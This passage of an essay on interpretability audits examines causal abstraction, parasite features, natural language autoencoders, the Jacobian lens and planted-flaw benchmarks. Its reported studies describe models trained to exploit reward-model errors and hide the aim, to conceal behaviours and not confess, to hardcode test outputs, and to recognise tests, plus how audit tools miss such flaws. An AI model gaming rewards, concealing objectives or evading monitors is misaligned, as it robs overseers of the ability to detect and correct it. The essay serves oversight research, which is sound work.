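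An auditor can use a graph without trusting it completely. Suppose the graph of the false test report shows a strong path from the "misread log file" latent to the word "passed" and none from the "deception" latent. She can suppress the log-file latent in the original network and see whether the report changes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a useful control, which is to make the same intervention on an equal number of random latents from the same layers. If the report changes only when she suppresses the log-file latent, she has good evidence that this latent contributed. The missing path from "deception" is much weaker evidence that the model was honest, because deception could have influenced the report through the attention patterns or an error node.

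## Whether causal tests can settle which description is right

Someone who accepts these doubts about latents and attribution scores can still argue that experiments will settle which description is right. If two auditors disagree about how a model reaches its answers, each description predicts what changing an intermediate result will do, so they can make the change and see which prediction is correct. The result of a single patch depends on the comparison the auditor chose, but a full description implies thousands of predictions, and if the description is wrong, some of them should fail.

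### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a formal test. An algorithm counts as a correct higher-level description of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One algorithm for the puzzle has three steps:

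1. Set B₁ to 0 if the first two objects match and to 1 if they differ.
2. Set B₂ in the same way for the last two objects.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

A simple network could do this with two hidden units. If each object is coded as 0 or 1, the units compute u = |x₁ − x₂| and v = |x₃ − x₄|, and the network answers "yes" when |u − v| is 0.

To test whether u plays the role of B₁, an auditor runs the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1). The network outputs "no", because u is 0 and v is 1. She then sets u to 1, its value on a source input whose first pair differs. The algorithm predicts "yes", because B₁ and B₂ are now both 1. The network also outputs "yes", since |1 − 1| = 0. This is an interchange intervention, which combines activation patching with a prediction from an algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's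 prediction.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. Suppose the two units instead hold p = u + v and q = v, and the network answers "yes" when |p − 2q| is 0. The base input gives p = 1 and q = 1, and a source input with u = 1 and v = 0 gives p = 1 and q = 0. Replacing either unit's value alone with its value from the source input leaves the answer at "no", although the algorithm still predicts "yes".

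The auditor therefore needs an alignment map, an invertible function that translates activations into coordinates matching the algorithm's variables. Here the map turns (p, q) into (p − q, q). The base activation becomes (0, 1), the swap changes it to (1, 1), and translating back gives p = 2 and q = 1. Now |2 − 2| = 0 and the network outputs "yes".

Researchers often find the map with a method called distributed alignment search. They choose an algorithm, decide which coordinates should stand for which variable, and train the map until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the pairs puzzle matched the three-step algorithm after a rotation of its activations. They could not find a match when they treated groups of units as the variables.

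### Why an unrestricted map succeeds

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm that solves a task will match almost any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can. It also makes four assumptions about the network:

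- It gives the right answer to every input.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer, so the hidden state determines the input.
- At every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden state.
- It has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with some left over.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

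The proof constructs a map that makes every swap succeed. In outline:

1. The map identifies the input from the hidden state.
2. It works out what value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and writes the value into one coordinate. The other coordinates keep enough information to identify the input.
3. The auditor swaps in a different value from a source input. The coordinates now describe a combination such as "this input, but with B₁ = 1", which no real input produces.
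4. The map has to translate this combination back into a hidden state. Since no real input uses the combination, whoever builds the map is free to choose the hidden state, and picks one from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The map itself performs the algorithm's computation in steps 2 and 4, so the swaps succeed whether or not the network computes anything like B₁. The same recipe works for an algorithm that copies x₁ and then solves the rest of the puzzle in a single step.

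### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They began with a small network that had learned the pairs puzzle. With linear maps, the network matched the three-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier layers, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the difference vanished and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

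A more realistic test used Pythia, a family of open language models, on the two-name task that researchers had earlier studied in GPT-2, where the model must finish a sentence with the right name. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses that order to choose one. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the models' weights were random.

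The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes the network solves the task. But they make the problem easier to see, because an untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have learned one.

Researchers had a similar problem with probes powerful enough to compute the answer themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that without proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. The same problem arises with interventions when the auditor uses a powerful map to choose what to change, even though interventions were meant to avoid it.

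Causal tests therefore still require an auditor to make assumptions about representation. If she allows every map, she learns almost nothing when an algorithm passes. Allowing only linear maps makes failure possible, but she may then reject a correct algorithm because the network stores its variables nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features of interest are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to balance the two.

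### Simpler maps and new inputs

Some of the Pythia results favour simple maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the naming task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's, as one would hope from a test that measures the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map itself may have learned some of the task.

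Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition, physical systems count as carrying out computations far too easily. Geiger and colleagues keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, because even a strange map gives the researcher real control over the network. But they deny that every algorithm implemented in this sense explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs.

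Their example is a child who solves the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces. If she does this by comparing the two pairs, she should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the original test did not show that she compares the pairs. Likewise, a map built from structures the network does not rely on gives little reason to expect success on new cases.

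This requirement excludes some bad maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with a different set. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on which new inputs the auditor tries. She can vary names, topics and languages, but she may have no suitable inputs for testing whether a model behaves differently when it assigns almost no probability to being watched.

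### A linear map that joins unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked in Pythia for an invented grammatical rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. A model following this rule would continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Pythia does not follow the rule, but a linear map made it look as if changing the subject's gender changed the verb.

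Suppose a model's activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The model chooses a plural verb when n is above 0 and never uses g, so a single man (−1, −1) and a single woman (1, −1) both get singular verbs.

If the map instead turns (g, n) into (g, n − g), the man's activation becomes (−1, 0). When the auditor swaps in the woman's first coordinate, it becomes (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1. The model then chooses a plural verb, so gender seems to control grammatical number, but only because the map joined a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that, under certain conditions, an invertible linear map can always create one, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

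The second case is more worrying because its hypothesis was plausible, whereas nobody would believe the gender rule. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark proposed that it might use a variable for carrying the one. If it does, giving 27 + 64 = 91 the carry value from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, should change the first answer to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions could, even on sums not used to train it.

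Sutter and colleagues then removed those two dimensions from the model. It still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same after they removed two random dimensions. Other components may have compensated, but the result is strong evidence that the model hardly needs these dimensions to add. The geometry also looked wrong, because one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, the same direction could both separate singular from plural subjects and change the answer.

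An auditor studying test awareness could run into this problem. A model may well have one direction that separates tests from real use and another that makes refusals more likely. A linear map could join them, and the swaps would then suggest that the model refuses because it recognises a test, even if the first direction has no effect on whether it refuses.

The auditor can run both of Sutter and colleagues' checks on her own model. She can remove the suspect dimensions, and she can see whether one direction both separates the inputs and steers the output. Interpreting the results is harder. Sutter and colleagues admit that it isn't easy to define when two directions work independently. They could rely on English grammar in the gender case, but the auditor has no equivalent standard for deciding whether recognising a test should affect a refusal.

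### How many explanations pass

A causal test might also pass several incompatible explanations of the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Even this simple function can be computed in different ways, for example as

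(x or y) and not (x and y)

or as

(x and not y) or (y and not x).

They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted. They found 85 that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they listed the ways of assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit so that the gates fitted the units' activations. They found about 536 such assignments per circuit on average, 45,543 in total.

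Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 different ways to fit them to the network. The researchers matched the algorithms' variables directly to groups of units, so these results did not depend on a complicated map.

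Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it significantly further.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, each of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

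Some of this disagreement would not matter to an auditor. If two accounts of XOR agree on every possible input, choosing between them makes no difference to safety. A language model also does far more than four tasks, so fewer explanations may fit everything it does. The results matter when rival explanations agree on the inputs the auditor has tested but differ on others. Her evidence then underdetermines the explanation, and preferring the simplest one may not solve the problem, since sparsity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

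Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that the search for mechanisms is hopeless. Researchers who want explanations mainly for prediction or control can accept more than one, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. Those who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every part of the network and give causal grounds for leaving any part out. They could also require it to pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be less severe in language models, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

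*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same language model can overlap very little when researchers draw a new sample of the data. Some of this variation may be noise that more data would reduce, but no amount of data would decide between explanations that agree on every test. An auditor can at least repeat her search on fresh samples and report how much the circuit changes.

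### Two accounts of the same mechanism

A dispute about group multiplication shows that the choice of method can affect which explanation researchers find. A mathematical group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Researchers trained small networks to take two such operations and output their combination.

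Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn each operation into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and convert the product back into an operation. They generalised an earlier explanation, in which networks use sines and cosines to add numbers on a clock face, and described that method as a special case of matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, began by "staring at the weights and activations". They noticed that the inputs to one neuron were nearly constant within certain classes of operations, called cosets. For example, sorting the shuffles of five cards by where they send the top card gives five cosets of 24 shuffles each. Almost every neuron they examined took only a few values, which corresponded to cosets of some kind. They concluded that the network identifies the combined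 operation from the cosets that contain it, much as one could identify a shuffle from where each card ends up.

Both papers passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, Wilson Wu and others reconciled them within a single framework in a third paper, published in 2025. Wu and colleagues found that each was partly right, and that the results could not be compared directly because the experimental methods differed. The researchers who found matrices had started from the mathematics of an earlier algorithm, while those who found classes had started from the values of single neurons.

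The dispute is a warning for auditors because it arose even though the networks were tiny, the task had an exact mathematical description, and the researchers could make any intervention they liked. It also shows that further work can correct a partial explanation, though here that took about two years.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also tried to unify the findings. The researchers expected networks doing clock arithmetic to use exact cosets, but much of what the networks had learned did not fit. They therefore introduced "approximate cosets", which they say also connect clock arithmetic with shuffles. They changed their hypothesis because of the data, which is a good sign, but a looser concept is also easier to fit to any network.

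Chughtai and colleagues also concluded that interpreting one network was not enough to know how another would work. Their networks seemed to share a general method, but the particular matrices they learned varied with the random seed. This supports auditing each model separately rather than borrowing the details of an explanation from a different model.

### Starting from the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while the methods discussed so far mostly divide up its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes splitting the weights into components that add up to the original network, with as few of them as possible required for any one input.

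For example, suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 3, so that (x, y) becomes (2x, 3y). One component could produce (2x, 0) and another (0, 3y), in which case only the first is needed when y is 0. Alternatively, two identical components could each produce (x, 1.5y). These add up to the same layer, but every nonzero input needs both. Parameter decomposition would therefore produce the first split.

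The approach should appeal to an auditor who doubts that every feature is a direction in activation space, because it does not assume so. It also describes the network's own weights instead of a separate dictionary.

Parameter decomposition replaces the claim about directions with other assumptions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour for each data point, averaged over the training data. This is a general claim about computation, and a network could work in a way that has no such short description. The method uses attribution scores to estimate which components the network uses on an input, so it may share their faults. Because it averages over the training data, it may also miss mechanisms behind rare misconduct, just as SAEs tend to miss rare features.

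## Checking audit tools against each other and against known answers

According to premise 5, a verdict is no better supported than the assumptions it needs. But an auditor can have good reasons to trust a tool whose theory is doubtful, as the microscopists in Hacking's example did.

A tool can earn such trust by agreeing with other tools, or by finding the right answer in cases where researchers already know it.

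### When agreement counts

Suppose an auditor searches a model for a flaw with a probe, an SAE and a steering vector. There is an 80% chance that the network represents the flaw as a direction. If it does, each tool misses the flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others. If it doesn't, all three miss it. Each tool on its own therefore misses the flaw with probability

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44.

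If the three tools failed for unrelated reasons, they would all miss it with probability 0.44³, or about 9%. The true figure is

0.8 × 0.3³ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.22.

No matter how many tools of this kind the auditor adds, the chance that all of them miss the flaw will never fall below 20%. Adding one tool that does not need directions would help more. If it missed half of all flaws, whatever the other tools found, it would cut the chance that every tool misses the flaw from 22% to 11%.

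Tools can also give the same false alarm. Researchers often build a probe and a steering vector from the same pairs of honest and dishonest texts. If the dishonest texts are also more dramatic, both tools may capture drama, and their agreement will be weak evidence that either one captures honesty.

### Translating activations into words and back

Anthropic has developed a tool that does not split activations into directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that translate an activation into text and back. The activation verbalizer from the Mythos Preview audit is one half of such a pair. Training repeats three steps:

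1. The verbalizer, a copy of the audited model, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor, made from the earlier layers of another copy, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small error.

The pair is trained to minimise the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. A text that leaves out something important, such as that the model is writing a poem, makes the activation harder to reconstruct.

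This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries of ordinary texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. This step kept the text readable, whereas in early experiments without it, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code. The finished pairs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations, compared with 30–40% after training on the summaries alone.

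### How Anthropic corroborated the explanations

The most convincing check concerned early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples in the training data. Anyone with access could read these examples, so the evidence did not depend on any theory of activations.

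In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, showing that latents for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph is evidence of where the number came from, but it does not settle whether they were right about the deception.

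They also tested whether the content of an explanation affects behaviour. The model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took an explanation that mentioned the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

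Unspoken awareness of being tested is harder to check because nobody can observe what the model believes. The researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it as aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any. Among 50 real coding sessions they flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. They then tried to change the model's belief and see whether the measure followed:

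- When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried, although several of the differences were within noise.
- When they steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.

The verbalizer could have failed these checks, so they count in its favour, but each result could also have another explanation. A verbalizer that only recognised the style of a test question would also change its reports when the wording became more realistic. Steering adds a vector for "this is a test" to the activations that the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer might describe that vector even if the model did not believe it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, and warn against reading it as the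 probability that the model assigns to being tested. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer reported awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it.

### What the verbalizer assumes

The verbalizer's explanations often include made-up details. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the input text. Auditors are mostly interested in claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", and they have to assume that the same patterns hold there.

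The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can draw its own conclusions. If an activation encodes both a wrong number and a user who expects the right one, the verbalizer might write "deception" even though the audited model has not drawn that conclusion. A linear probe is too simple to make this mistake, but it would miss information that the network stores non-linearly, which the verbalizer may be able to read. Because the two tools have partly different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between a probe and an SAE.

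Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between SAE latents and explanations, but say the agreement is hard to measure because the explanations are usually more specific. This general agreement does not help much when the two tools conflict over one concept, as they did over the deleted test file.

Like an SAE, the verbalizer learns by reconstructing activations, so rare content has little influence on what it learns. It also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it too slow to use on every token of a long session, so auditors must choose which tokens to examine.

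### Reading what a model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce a different readout, the Jacobian lens. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers argue that language models have a small set of representations with a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences. An auditor can use the lens without accepting the comparison with brains.

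The lens measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would alter the last layer, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging over many tokens and a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, the auditor multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the step that the model normally uses to choose its next token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same step directly to the activation, without J_ℓ, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates.

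In safety tests of Claude models, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared near the top of the list although the model had not written them. Removing the representations of these words sometimes exposed bad behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

Because the lens averages over contexts, it can miss a direction whose effects cancel out. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score for "trick" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens shows nothing, even though the direction matters a great deal in each context. The lens also assumes that the effect of a push is proportional to the size of the push, and it can directly detect only concepts with one-token names.

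The lens assigns each word a direction at each layer, so it assumes linearity, as probes and SAEs do. But it selects directions by their effect on the model's output, while an SAE selects them by how well they rebuild activations. If the two agree, the finding is less likely to be an artifact of reconstruction. The lens also shares a weakness with the verbalizer, since both work best on content that the model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a secret trigger might be unable to describe it, even if other tools could detect it.

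### Testing methods on a system that people understand

Tools may agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers also test them where the answer is known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know how the chip works at every level. Jonas and Kording had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and could change any of them, which is about as much access as an auditor has to a neural network.

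Jonas and Kording (2017) removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that only that game happened to need. A naive researcher who saw only the results of the removals might conclude that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

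Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although these had no direct role in setting it. Other methods gave better results. An analysis of which parts of the chip predict activity in other parts found some real connections but missed an obvious one. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Even so, they judged that none of this came close to explaining how the chip processes information.

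Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and three games are a narrow sample of what a chip can do. An auditor may also need much less than a full explanation. But the "Donkey Kong transistor" is a direct warning about ablation, because every experiment gave a correct result and only the interpretation was wrong. A component that a model needs in order to deceive might similarly do something ordinary, such as tracking what the user has read.

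### Looking for a planted objective

Nobody has a complete description of a large language model's mechanisms to check audit tools against, so researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors can find it with the tools. This tests whether a tool leads auditors to the right verdict, but they could still reach that verdict for the wrong reason.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others, describes an early exercise of this kind. During training, a separate reward model scores a chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide why it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that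 it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three identified the objective. The most successful team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's work. It gave the model the phrase "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", searched the active SAE latents, and found one for errors in reward models. The texts that activated this latent led the team to the training documents that explained the objective.

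Anthropic first took this as a sign that the SAE had extracted hidden knowledge, then compared the SAE with an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same phrase. The search found the documents just as well. The SAE did better with an omelette recipe that included chocolate. A search for that recipe found only recipes, while the latents active during the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Switching those latents on and off showed that they helped put chocolate in the recipe.

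The only team without access to the training data failed. With four teams this could be chance, but it suggests that success depended largely on access to the data. Anthropic adds that for real flaws, there may not be a small set of documents that explains them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to an automated auditor. When given a verbalizer but no training data, the auditor could discover that the model was exploiting known errors. An SAE trained on general text did not reliably help. The verbalizer's result is encouraging because its training text did not include the documents about reward models. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already encoded some of that information. The test also covers only one planted objective.

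The result also depended on the layer. The verbalizer that succeeded read activations from just before the middle of the network. Others, trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network, mentioned the individual quirks but not the reward model behind them. Earlier work had not found latents for reward-model errors at later layers either. An auditor who used both tools at later layers would have seen them agree and could have missed the objective.

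### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much broader test possible by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

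The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess described the behaviour. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the network's internals. The most successful of these asked the audited model to continue pieces of raw text and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

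White-box tools had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged the results of five of them: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
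| Conversations | Examples only | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types, though they helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in a model trained on documents. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with either of two prompting tools.

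The agent, rather than the tools, caused some of these failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. SAE latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems were active, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have used the hint. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool and an auditor work together, and its results could change as agents improve. The benchmark also did not include natural language autoencoders.

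Every model in the suite had a hidden behaviour, and the agent knew there was something to find. Its success rates therefore measure how often an audit finds a flaw, but not how often it would report one in a sound model.

### Whether planted flaws are a fair test

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. If it does, the way an unplanted flaw arises may also affect how easy it is to find. They used different methods to plant each of three harmless quirks: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted training so that the models within each group showed the quirk about equally often, which meant that differences between them could not simply reflect how obvious the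 behaviour was.

Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that the researchers had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in new models trained on the first models' answers. One possible reason is that the unnatural style of the original training texts left a trace in the first models, which the new models didn't pick up because they learned from ordinary answers.

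The most realistic method worked the quirk into an existing stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With this method, activation oracles were right only 10.8% of the time. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be noise. But the ranking of the methods varied by quirk and tool, and it changed when the researchers switched to a different base model, so an auditor can't apply a fixed correction for the training method.

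In most of these tests, the tools could also compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. They generally did worse without that comparison, and the auditor of a new commercial model may have no version without the flaw to compare it with. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to deception in a large model.

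Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that a model organism should show the planted behaviour, keep the general abilities of the model it came from, and have answers and activations that look natural. Many existing model organisms fall short. Some, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Testing audit methods on such models makes questioning models look less effective than it is.

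These measures correlated with what the tools could find, but not always in the same direction. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' suite, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients in medical models. For a bias about race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with better medical knowledge (0.49), but for a bias about gender, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these correlations do not show that realism itself makes a flaw easier or harder to detect.

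They recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

In one model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent, while the model recovered some of its medical accuracy. Better model organisms of this kind would make tests fairer, but they would not show that naturally occurring flaws look the same inside a network as planted ones.

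### What a clean result is worth

Premise 5 is too strong, because a good track record can support a verdict even when the theory behind the tool is doubtful. But the auditor must instead assume that the flaws she is looking for resemble those on which the tool has performed well.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw. A tool correctly clears 810 of the 900 sound models, or 90%. It catches 90% of the flaws planted in model organisms but only 30% of flaws that arose naturally.

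| | If the tool catches 90% | If the tool catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that pass | 10 | 70 |
| Sound models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model that passed is flawed | 10 / 820 = 1.2% | 70 / 880 = 8.0% |
| Chance that a model that failed is flawed | 90 / 180 = 50% | 30 / 120 = 25% |

Before the audit, each model had a 10% chance of being flawed. If the tool catches flaws at the benchmark rate, a clean result removes most of that risk. At the lower rate, it removes only a fifth. An alarm is a good reason to investigate at either rate. If the auditor considers the two rates equally likely, she should expect the tool to catch 60% of flaws. Out of 1,000 models, 850 would then get a clean result and 40 of those would be flawed, a remaining risk of 4.7%.

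The fall from 90% to 30% is hypothetical but plausible. The accuracy of activation oracles fell by a similar factor, from 41.1% to 16.3%, when Szablewski and colleagues changed only how a model acquired its quirk.

Choosing which rate to apply depends on a general claim about training and representation. An auditor who uses the rate from model organisms must assume that ordinary training leaves the same kind of internal traces as deliberate planting.

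Developers could build up a tool's track record on flaws that arose naturally, such as the replies in Russian. But they noticed that flaw because the model displayed it openly, and a record of such cases would be weak evidence of how well the tool finds flaws that a model conceals. A more cautious auditor could test her tool on many kinds of model organism, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend, and use the lowest rate she finds. Even that rate may be too optimistic, because Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect than any they planted.

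## Whether audits that rest on general claims can still replace a general theory

According to the sixth step of the argument, audits depend on the general theory their supporters hoped to do without. Premises 3 and 5 were too strong, but some verdicts, especially the verdict that a model hides no deception, still rest on a few claims about networks in general. An audit can rely on such claims without needing a general theory. Similarly, people who trusted mercury thermometers assumed that mercury expands steadily as it warms, long before anyone had a good theory of heat.

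### Three things people call a general theory

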